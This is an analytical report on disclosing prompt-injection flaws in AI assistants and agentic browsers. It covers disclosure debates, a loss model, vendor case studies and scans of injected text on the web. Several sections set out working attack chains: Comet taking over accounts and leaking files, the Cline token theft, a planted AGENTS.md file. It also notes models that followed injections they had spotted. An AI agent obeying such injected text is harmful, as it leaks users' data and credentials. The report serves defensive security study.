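Bargury and Cox disagree about what people can do with a prompt that they cannot patch. Bargury thinks defenders can still act on a demonstration by giving an agent less access or deciding not to buy it. Cox treats a published prompt as useful to defenders only for patching, which would be futile, while attackers can use it immediately. In terms of Swire's model, Bargury thinks disclosing prompts helps defenders a lot, while Cox thinks it helps attackers a lot and defenders very little.

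If prompts are as plentiful as Cox believes, attackers should not need to take theirs from a library. Her best answer is that a good starting point saves them time, but how much time would have to be measured. The problem for Bargury is that customers can learn from a demonstration without seeing the prompt. Rehberger's 2023 screenshot of an email theft, for example, showed that ChatGPT's plugins were dangerous without revealing the injected text. A researcher can withhold the wording and still give the public most of what Bargury wants them to have, but other researchers then cannot check the result.

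### The missing control

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker avoids much of this dispute by arguing that an injection is usually how an attack is delivered, and that the real flaw is what the application lets the model do next. He estimates from experience, not from a count, that this is true of about 95% of cases. His example is an assistant that summarises a user's email and obeys a hidden request in one of the messages. The attacker might get the summary in three ways.

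| What the assistant does | What the company can change |
|---|---|
| Displays a picture whose web address contains the summary | Ask the user before loading outside content, or allow pictures only from a few trusted domains |
| Emails the summary to the attacker | Require the user to approve every outgoing message |
| Opens a web address that contains the summary | Remove web access, require approval, or allow only addresses the user has supplied |

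One hidden message, with small changes, could trigger any of these. Thacker counts them as three flaws because each needs a separate fix. He earns money from bug bounties, so he has a financial reason to count three flaws instead of one. He complains that he and his friends lose money when companies reject separate reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. But his reason for counting the flaws separately also holds for a company that pays no bounties.

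Others who test systems for a living have reached similar views. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) attributes most of the risk in companies' AI systems to familiar security failures, made worse by the systems' wider access. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team separately records the attacker's technique (a jailbreak, for example), the weakness in the system and the resulting harm. Even Cox had written, in *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong* (2025), that the security of agents depends heavily on their architecture.

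Companies do not always add the missing control, even when it is well known. In May 2026 Willison described how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak a user's files through images in messages it sent to the user's own inbox. A researcher had reported a similar leak through images in Google's programming tool Antigravity, and according to Willison, Google classified the report as "intended behavior". Thacker's approach helps a researcher describe what the company should change, but the company still has to agree that there is a flaw.

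Thacker makes an exception for the remaining 5% of cases, in which there is no permission to remove. Suppose a company uses a model to read its security logs and raise an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. An intruder can write text into the logs that stops the model from raising the alarm. The company could have a person check every entry, but then it would have little reason to use the model. Thacker accepts that the injection itself is the vulnerability here, and that the company can only make it less likely to work.

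Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, thinks prompt injection is always a vulnerability. His main argument is that SQL injection also consists of a system treating data as commands, and nobody calls it a mere delivery mechanism. It has an entry, CWE-89, in a standard list of software weaknesses. He also compares the model to the Pope, whose work requires him to walk among thousands of people. Miessler argues that the Pope's closeness to the crowd is still a vulnerability, and that calling it one encourages people to think of alternatives, such as a hologram. He hopes that calling prompt injection a vulnerability will likewise keep people looking for designs that separate instructions from data.

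Miessler admits that ordinary language has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and he accepts that bounty programmes have good reason to ask for a specific attack and its consequences. He and Thacker therefore disagree about little in practice. A list of general weaknesses can include prompt injection, as Miessler wants, while a report to a company describes the control missing from its product, as Thacker wants. Thacker's distinction matters more for disclosure, because a company can repair a missing control during an embargo.

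### The loss formula applied to a prompt

The loss formula for ordinary software flaws can show which of these disagreements matter most. The numbers are again invented for illustration. Suppose that no fix arrives for 365 days and that attackers find a working prompt on their own at a rate *r* of 0.1 per day, which means after ten days on average. Suppose also that users who hear of the attack avoid a share *m* of 30% of the loss. If *L* is the daily loss once attackers have a working prompt, secrecy costs

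*L* × [365 − (1 − e^(−0.1 × 365))/0.1] ≈ 355 *L*

and publication costs

*L* × (1 − 0.3) × 365 = 255.5 *L*

Publication results in less total loss because secrecy delays the attackers by only about ten days in the year. But this assumes that publication does not increase the number of attacks. If publication multiplies the daily loss by more than about 1.4, secrecy results in less total loss. If users avoid half of the loss, that threshold rises to about 1.9.

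| Share of the loss users avoid (*m*) | Cost of publication without extra attacks | Multiplication of attacks at which secrecy becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 *L* | Secrecy is already slightly cheaper |
| 30% | 255.5 *L* | About 1.4 |
| 50% | 182.5 *L* | About 1.9 |
| 90% | 36.5 *L* | About 9.7 |

The first row is close to Cox's view, since she thinks defenders gain nothing. Miessler would choose a row further down and expect few extra attacks, because good attackers already have their own tools. Once rediscovery is fast, its exact speed hardly matters. If attackers took one day on average instead of ten, the loss under secrecy would be 364 *L* and the threshold for *m* = 30% would still be about 1.4. But if *r* were 0.001, as in the example for ordinary software, the loss under secrecy would be only about 59 *L*, and publication would be much worse than secrecy even without extra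 attacks.

None of the four writers measured how much publishing a prompt multiplies attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on ordinary software at least doubled after disclosure. The same increase for prompts would favour secrecy in the second and third rows, but the effect may well be smaller, because an attacker who hasn't seen the published prompt can have a model write another.

The calculation also compares publication only with complete silence. A researcher can instead warn the public that an email assistant leaks data through pictures, but leave out the prompt. If this warning alone let users avoid 30% of the loss and brought no extra attacks, the total loss would be 255.5 *L*. Adding the prompt might raise the share avoided to 35%, because developers can test their systems with it, but also increase attacks by 20%. The total loss would then be 0.65 × 1.2 × 365, or about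 285 *L*, which is still better than silence but worse than the warning alone. In this example, an increase in attacks of about 8% would cancel the benefit of adding the prompt.

### Attack strings and attack chains

Whether publication helps defenders therefore depends on how long a fix takes, how soon attackers would find the same attack themselves, how much of the loss users can avoid, and how many extra attacks publication causes. These factors differ between strings and chains.

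| Quantity | Attack string | Attack chain |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a fix | No clear end, though training may make the string less reliable | Often days or months, if the company agrees to change the product |
| Time until attackers find an equivalent | Probably short, because they can rephrase old strings and automate the search | Varies, since some routes are obvious from a product's features and others depend on a hidden mistake |
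| Loss that users avoid after publication | Little more than after a warning without the string | Potentially most of it, if they can switch off the feature or disconnect an account |
| Extra attacks after publication | Mostly by people who could not write a string themselves | Possibly many before the repair, and later on other products with the same gap |

For a chain, an embargo can be worthwhile even when attackers are quick. Suppose again that *r* is 0.1 and *m* is 30%, but that the company fixes the product within 15 days, whether or not the flaw is public. Losses are then about 7.2 *L* with secrecy and 10.5 *L* with publication. If users can easily protect themselves, so that *m* is 90%, losses with publication fall to 1.5 *L*, and publication is better than secrecy unless it multiplies attacks by more than about five.

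Publishing makes much more difference if the company will not act on a private report. Cato Networks (2025) reported the same attack chain to Microsoft and Google. Microsoft fixed it after 68 days. Google classified the behaviour as intended and let the researchers decide when to publish, and the problem was still there in late November. The researchers had no fix from Google to wait for, so staying silent longer would only have kept users from protecting themselves.

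## Reported attacks on assistants and browsers, and what followed each report, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw behind EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. The security company Aim reported it in January 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), published the details only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the patch to May and the publication to 11 June, so Aim withheld the details for about five months.

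To attack Copilot, an attacker only had to send an email. Copilot searches a company's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context window. If it retrieved the attacker's email, the injected text could make the model copy private data into a link's address. Willison (2025) calls this an extended version of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Aim's researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule about privileges would also prevent this.

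Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical and told customers they did not need to act. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, it also said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own records, so it is better placed than anyone to know, but outsiders cannot check. EchoLeak is about as favourable a case for an embargo as one could find, because a single company could and did fix the product for every customer at once, though customers were still exposed for four months to a risk they had not heard of.

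### Brave's reports on Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, took much less time to respond to its first report, but its fix was inadequate. Its Comet browser has an agent that can open pages and act in the user's accounts. Chaikin and Sahib, who work at the rival browser company Brave, examined Comet while building a similar agent and described what they found in *Agentic Browser Security*. In their demonstration, an attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's mailbox, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

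Brave reported this attack to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 11 August Brave announced that it would publish in a week. Its tests on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and it published on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

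In the same publication, Brave advised other browser makers to check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for, and to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing so that users don't start it by accident. Brave also recommended familiar measures, such as requiring the user's approval before sending an email.

Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI followed several of Brave's recommendations when it released its Atlas browser that October. Sahib works for Brave, and OpenAI may have reached the same conclusions by itself. If he is right, publishing Perplexity's flaw also improved OpenAI's browser. Comparing only the effects on Perplexity's customers and their attackers would miss that benefit.

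Brave published more findings on 21 October in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib. They say they reported the screenshot attack on Comet on 1 October and told Perplexity the next day that they would publish. They gave Fellou, another AI browser, 62 days before publishing. Fellou's flaw was easier to exploit, since the user only had to send the agent to the attacker's page. They withheld details of a third flaw, in Opera Neon, at the maker's request and released them later. Willison said at the time that it was unclear whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed anything. If they hadn't, the publication gave attackers two working methods and users a reason to keep these agents away from their mail.

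### The hard boundary on local files

The day after Brave's second publication, Zenity, the company that Michael Bargury co-founded, reported another attack on Comet. Comet's agent could display the files on a user's computer, as an ordinary browser does when the user types in a folder's location. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* (2026) describes how a calendar invitation made the agent do this for an attacker. The top of the invitation looked normal, but below many blank lines was text for the agent. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, this text sent the agent to a website that presented searching the user's folders as part of accepting. Comet opened a file of passwords and then loaded a web address that contained them.

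Zenity's researchers developed the injection using their own attacker and victim accounts. An attacker could do the same, revising the injection until it worked reliably and then using it once on a real target. A limit on failed attempts against the victim would not stop this. Zenity points out that the practice runs generate activity that the browser's maker has a chance to notice.

Perplexity received the report on 22 October 2025 and acknowledged the flaw on 4 December. It released its first fix on 23 January 2026, three days after a 90-day deadline would have run out. Zenity found that a slightly different form of address still reached the files, and extended its deadline to 120 days. A second fix was confirmed on 13 February, 114 days after the report, and Zenity (2026) announced the attack on 3 March.

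The fix is a hard boundary in Comet's code that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model has read. The user can still open them. After the fix, Zenity published the full injected text, which could no longer access files through Comet, although someone might adapt it for another agent.

Perplexity could have built this boundary before anyone reported an attack. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it already stated on a help page, quoted by Willison, that the agent had no access to the user's file system or saved passwords. A boundary around files leaves other routes open. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a second attack by Zenity, in which Comet's agent misused a password manager that the user had allowed it to operate. Perplexity dealt with the browser's part in this attack before publication too.

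### Atlas, and one attack on six products

Atlas could not read local files, but it could use any website where the user was logged in. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Zenity researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions then made it open WhatsApp in the browser and message every contact, asking them to sign up too so that the attack could spread.

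In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket with the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from clicking the button to place the order, so the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do so. Rufus placed the order without being injected itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Amazon should receive the report.

Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and Zenity presented the attacks in early August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* (2026) described the attacks as still unpatched and said there was no easy patch because they rely on the agent's intended function. OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to its newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts can be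 true, since a company can make an attack less likely to work without removing the agent's access to other websites.

By then OpenAI was about to close Atlas, on 9 August, so publication could do little further harm to Atlas users, though it was more of a concern for users of the browser's successors. OpenAI had also given users a general warning in December, before Zenity's report, that "wide latitude makes it easier" for hidden content to influence an agent (Nolan, 2025). But signing up for a newsletter is a narrow request, so a user who heeded the warning might still have fallen victim.

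Zenity had reported similar attacks on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome in December and January. In one, a user who asked for a summary of his latest emails could lose the contents of his mailbox and control of his Slack account. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label bounty programmes usually give to reports they don't intend to treat as flaws. So Zenity had no fix to wait for, but still waited about seven months to publish.

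The security company LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led agents to treat the situation as a game that ended with the theft of a login key. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the attack worked on all six products LayerX tried, which makes the vendors' responses easier to compare. By LayerX's account, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. The same embargo would have helped OpenAI's customers but only kept customers of the three companies that did not reply from learning about the risk. Perplexity had built a hard boundary after a report from Zenity a few months earlier, so a vendor's past behaviour is not a reliable guide to how it will handle the next report.

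### How an attacker could publish software as Cline

Unlike the attacks described above, the attack on Cline had known victims. It began while the researcher who had found the flaw was still waiting for a reply.

Cline is an open-source programming assistant whose developers claim five million installations. They keep their code on GitHub, a website where outsiders can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they set up Claude to read and answer new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run any command on the computer where it worked. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands there.

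That computer was temporary and had few permissions, so an attacker needed several more steps to do serious damage. The security researcher who found the flaw, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, sets them out:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title persuades Claude to install a piece of software.
2. The software runs as soon as Claude installs it, before Claude could inspect what it does. It replaces files in a cache, a store that Cline's automated jobs share to save time.
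3. At night, another job builds an experimental version of Cline. It loads the attacker's files from the cache and runs them.
4. This job has access to Cline's publishing tokens, the digital keys that authorise a new release. The attacker's files send these out.
5. The tokens for the experimental version also work for the normal one, so the attacker can publish software under Cline's name.

Only the first step of the attack is prompt injection. The later steps exploit ordinary mistakes in how Cline had set up its jobs and tokens or, in Thacker's terms, several missing controls. Cline could stop the attack at any of these later steps without making Claude more resistant to injection. Khan suggested removing Claude's ability to run commands, keeping the cache out of the jobs that publish releases, and using a separate account for experimental versions.

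### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, after another researcher had tried to help by asking the team on its chat server, and to the chief executive on 18 January. He wrote to the security address again on 7 February and got a ticket number. On 9 February he published everything, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows (the automated jobs that ran Claude) within 30 minutes.

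An unauthorised version of Cline appeared on 17 February. Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) found that the attack had started before Khan's post, although Bargury first suspected that the attacker had read it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who reports it |
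|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately | Khan, Cline |
| 2 January | Khan's tests, with injected text, are visible in a public copy of Cline's code | Bargury |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue on Cline's real site with an injection in the title, and closes it about five minutes later | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in a way that suggests tampering | Khan |
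| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflows and starts replacing its tokens | Khan, Cline |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that he has working tokens; Khan warns Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens | Khan |
| 17 February | Somebody uses a token that Cline had failed to revoke to publish a new version | Khan, Cline |

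The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours on npm, a public site from which programmers install software. It contained the normal program plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads and quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the instruction did not start it.

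### Three accounts of the attack

Khan, Cline and Bargury agree on how the attack chain worked and on Cline's failure to answer. They differ most on where the attacker came from. Khan noticed the failures in the nightly job because he had been checking whether anybody was exploiting the flaw. He thought Claude's workflow was the most obvious way in, but could not be sure. He also pointed out that the security company Aikido had publicly described the same mistake in other projects, and that he himself had publicly released Cacheract, a tool that automates the cache tampering. The failed jobs showed a sign that Cacheract leaves, so the attacker may have used it.

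Bargury investigated with an AI system built on Claude Code and recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. He says the attacker copied the issue's title from Khan's tests. Khan had made a copy of Cline's code to try the attack without touching the real project, and he confirmed to Bargury that this copy had been public until recently. The attacker's title named the same invented piece of software as Khan's tests, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. Culp had made a similar argument about worms that reused published file names.

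Other parts of Bargury's account are less certain. He states with "high" confidence that the account that opened the issue later published the unauthorised version, but nobody has shown that the same person did both. He thinks this person was hunting for bounties, because the account had also attacked a practice project that the software company New Relic set up for bounty hunters, and because OpenClaw is harmless. Yet the account's name imitated one of GitHub's own, and its owner disguised the issue as a user's mistake before closing it. Publishing software in a company's name is also well outside the rules of any normal bounty programme. Bargury favours open publication, so the finding that Khan's post did not cause the break-in suits him, but the dates come from a public archive, which others can check.

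Cline's account gives the most detail about the token. While replacing its tokens, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one. Rizwan says little about how or when the thief obtained it. He stresses that the exposure lasted about eight hours and did users little harm. That is true of the unauthorised version, but the thief had probably held the token for two weeks by then. Bargury considers the incident as severe as such incidents get, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware. Both assessments are reasonable, since Rizwan is judging only what the attacker did.

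### Silence, test material, publication and the token

The harm had several causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Cause | What it contributed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cline ignored the private report | The workflow was still open on 28 January | Strong, because Cline needed only 30 minutes once it acted |
| Khan's tests were public | The attacker copied from them | Fairly strong for the copying, but the attacker might have found the flaw anyway |
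| Khan published on 9 February | The workflow closed; the thief may have decided to act sooner | Strong for the closing, weak for the hurry |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | The thief could still publish on 17 February | Strong, because he used that token |

If Cline had read Khan's first message and reacted as it did in February, the attacker would have had no flaw to exploit. Willison (2026) also blames Cline's failure to respond. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable and promised to monitor its security address. This suggests neglect more than the calculation that Schneier attributed to vendors. It also limits the argument that the threat of publication makes vendors act, because a vendor that does not read its messages will not know about the threat.

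RFPolicy would have let Khan publish earlier, on about 8 January, almost three weeks before the attack. CERT's deadline would have passed on 15 February and Project Zero's on 1 April. The mistake in Cline's workflow was simple and the project published its own settings, so anyone looking for such mistakes could see it, and waiting longer mainly gave them more time. This is easier to say now than in January, when Khan had no reason to think that Cline would respond to a blog post in half an hour.

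The finder's public tests exposed much of what he was trying to keep secret, though he ran them carefully to avoid damaging the real project. Levy had worried about a different risk, that people who were told a secret would leak it. Testing on a private copy would have avoided the exposure, but it might not have protected Cline, because the attacker was already searching GitHub for badly designed workflows and Aikido had published the pattern.

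There is no sign that anybody used the 9 February post to break in. The workflow was gone within half an hour of the post, and the tampering had begun at least six days before it. The post may have encouraged the thief to use the token while it still worked. But it also led Cline to replace the tokens for its extension to VS Code, a popular code editor. That extension was a far better target than the npm package. Khan advised users to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version they knew to be good, and anyone who did so would not have received the 17 February version. So publication probably reduced the harm, although some of the 4,000 downloads might not have happened without it.

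The theft led to an unauthorised release because of the mistake with the token. Cline had a week after the anonymous email to find the mistake, and Khan had warned that the replacement might be incomplete. Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

### The cases side by side

In a later case, attackers seem to have acted before any researcher reported anything. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an attack that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Somebody had planted a file named AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for instructions about a project, in the downloads folder. The file contained instructions to install malware and send out the keys to the user's sessions. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful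 damage, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because their agents are meant to follow such files. An embargo would have protected nobody, since the attackers already had the method and users can protect themselves by not starting an agent in that folder.

| Case | Reported | Vendor's reply | Published | Fix | Known exploitation before publication | Known exploitation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
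| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Rated it critical | 11 June 2025 | Patch on Microsoft's side, finished in May | None, according to Microsoft | None known |
| Comet, page summaries | 25 July 2025 | First fix in two days | 20 August 2025 | Incomplete | None known | None known |
| Comet, screenshots | 1 October 2025 | Unclear | 21 October 2025 | Unclear | None known | None known |
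| Comet, local files (PleaseFix) | 22 October 2025 | Rated it critical | 3 March 2026 | Hard boundary, at the second attempt | None known | None known |
| Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | "Informative" | August 2026 | Unpatched, according to SecurityWeek | None known | None known |
| Atlas | January 2026 | Acknowledged it | August 2026 | Stronger protections, but no complete fix | None known | None known |
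| Cline | 1 January 2026 | None until publication | 9 February 2026 | Workflows removed; one token missed | Break-in from 28 January | Unauthorised release on 17 February |
| Planted AGENTS.md file | Found in use | Nothing to patch, according to the finder | 2026 | Users' own precautions | At least one computer | None known |

The clearest fixes were again changes to ordinary code, in Comet's access to local files and in Cline's workflows. Only one case had clear exploitation both before and after publication, and the later damage came from a token stolen before publication.

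The entries of "none known" do not show that publication is safe. Bargury could date the attack on Cline because GitHub's activity is public and archived. A theft from a Copilot or Comet user would leave traces in the company's private records or on the victim's computer, and the victim might see only a correct answer. There is some reason to expect attacks, since Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for them, and scans of the web have found injected text on public pages.

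A table like this one also leaves out any flaw that a researcher reported and the company fixed without either of them saying so. Aim, Zenity, LayerX and Forever Security all sell security products, and Brave competes with Perplexity, so each benefits from a frightening demonstration. They also gain reputation. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) lists PleaseFix as the best AI security research of the year, an award given by other security researchers. These interests affect which attacks people look for and how they describe them, but they do not make the findings false, and Perplexity and Microsoft confirmed the findings about their own products.

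Counting entries in incident databases would not solve this. The OECD's AI-generated entry on Zenity's presentation, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), treats messages that researchers sent in their own demonstration as harm to users. The AI Incident Database dates the Cline incident to 17 February, when the unauthorised version came out. Comparing that date with the date of Khan's post would make the case look like exploitation after disclosure, although the break-in came before the post.

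Nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had made a different choice about disclosure. If Zenity had published its attack on local files on the ninetieth day, Perplexity might have produced a working fix within hours, as Cline did, or thieves might have had several weeks to exploit the flaw.

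## What injected instructions on the open web look like, 2025 to 2026

For most prompt injections, outsiders cannot tell when exploitation began, so they cannot tell whether a disclosure came before it. Public web pages are easier to check than a company's logs, because anyone can download archived copies and search them for text addressed to AI models. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and found a good deal of injected text, but very little of it was an attempt to steal anything.

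### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). To build their list of search phrases, they collected examples from earlier research and reported attacks, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, and expanded the list to 3,963 by substituting synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two indexes of internet-connected computers, for servers that Common Crawl might have missed.

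A matching phrase is not necessarily an injection, because people who write about prompt injection use the same phrases. The team grouped the 31,206 matches by their surrounding text and checked by hand whether the text was an instruction to a machine or something else, such as a quotation in a tutorial. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, fewer than half of the matches were real injections, and these appeared on about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

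Most of the texts were copies of one another. The team sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, was on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. There are probably far fewer people behind the injections than pages containing them, since a site owner can add a line to every page with one setting.

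### Who placed the text, and why

Site owners placed 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. People posting job advertisements or product listings on someone else's platform placed another 17.6%. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar user contributions, which is where Brave's researchers hid their attack on Comet. The true share may be higher, because Common Crawl holds little social media.

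Khodayari and colleagues also worked out the purpose of each text. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model | 8,894 | Return random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the answer |
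| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Praise a product, cite this page or recommend a job candidate |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Most of these people were apparently trying to annoy, restrict or catch the programs that collect their pages. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but AI agents do not always follow it. These texts all count as prompt injection if a model follows them, but a photographer who forbids AI companies from copying his work is not really an attacker. The disruptive texts included 157 with commands to delete databases or files, which could do real damage if an agent had permission to run them.

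About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. A tool that passes only the page's text to the model would drop them, so many of these instructions probably never reach an assistant's context window.

The team checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive to see how long the text had been there. Of 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an injection. Thousands of pages therefore had injected text by October 2024, before researchers published their attacks on AI browsers. The true number may have been higher, because the search covered only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. When the team revisited the injections in visible or hidden page elements in January 2026, about a third were gone.

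### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise 100 real pages, each containing a different injection. They gave every model each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read all of the answers.

| Form of the page | Trials in which the model obeyed the injection |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% (8% for small models) |
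| HTML, with all its markup | 1.1% |
| Structured outline of the page as displayed | 1.1% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% |

A model reading a page's markup can see that a line is a comment or has a font size of zero. Converting the page to plain text removes that information, as it did for the white line under the leek soup recipe. Errors also explain part of the gap. Some HTML pages and full responses were too long for some models to process, so about 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the full-response trials ended in an error. But leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so errors cannot explain most of the gap.

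Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's, obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. They pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials, while small models did so in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to texts that site owners happened to write, and most of the texts were crude. The models also had no tools, so the trials don't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment. Attackers who test their wording against a product first, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet, should succeed much more often.

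### Google's scan

Google's threat intelligence teams also searched Common Crawl, which adds 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly edition. *AI threats in the wild* describes the results, and Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates it to 23 April 2026. The teams first searched for well-known injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each text by its purpose and by whether it fit the page's subject or was suspiciously out of place, and people checked the results.

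Google found much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues. Some site owners had hidden a line to make assistants change their tone. Others wanted summaries to include useful context, or their business to rank above its competitors. One tried to send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. The attempts at data theft were few and even less sophisticated, and the example Google printed was a site owner's experiment.

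Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the underlying counts. If they rose from 25 to 33, the increase could easily be chance. Chance could not explain a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, but one owner adding the same line to a large site might. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their work. That forecast is reasonable, but the 32% increase is weak evidence for it.

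Google's most relevant finding for the dispute over disclosure is that it saw no significant amount of advanced attacks using the data-theft prompts security researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research on a large scale.

### Scams, jokes and a pumpkin

Security companies have described individual cases in more alarming terms. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, wrote that attackers were actively using web-based injections as a weapon. Its report appeared on 3 March 2026, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*.

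A strong example is a page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, which sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page was clearly part of a scam. It contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways and labelled by method in the page's code, which told any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an AI reviewer in actual use.

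The report's twelve other cases are varied. One site posed as a popular betting company and told models it was the official site. Others tried to make an agent buy running shoes, donate money or take out a subscription. Another asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all of Unit 42's data, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%. The report itself opens with a notice telling AI agents how to treat the page, so a search that counted every instruction to a machine could well include it.

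Forcepoint, another security company, published its own collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani found his cases by searching for four stock phrases. One case is a site called Perceptive Pumpkin, which has a hidden comment instructing the reader's agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani considers the text ready for immediate use because it gives the exact amount and every step. Unit 42's collection includes the same site, so the two collections are not independent. Neither report mentions an agent that paid.

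Some of Forcepoint's other examples look less serious than their labels. Sewani lists one as an attempt to steal a secret key, but its text also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking exercises, that word means the prize, so the page may well be part of one. In another example, the owner of a technical blog wanted summaries to credit him by name and mention cows.

Sewani takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. Shared wording is weak evidence either way, because thousands of people could have copied the same sentence from social media.

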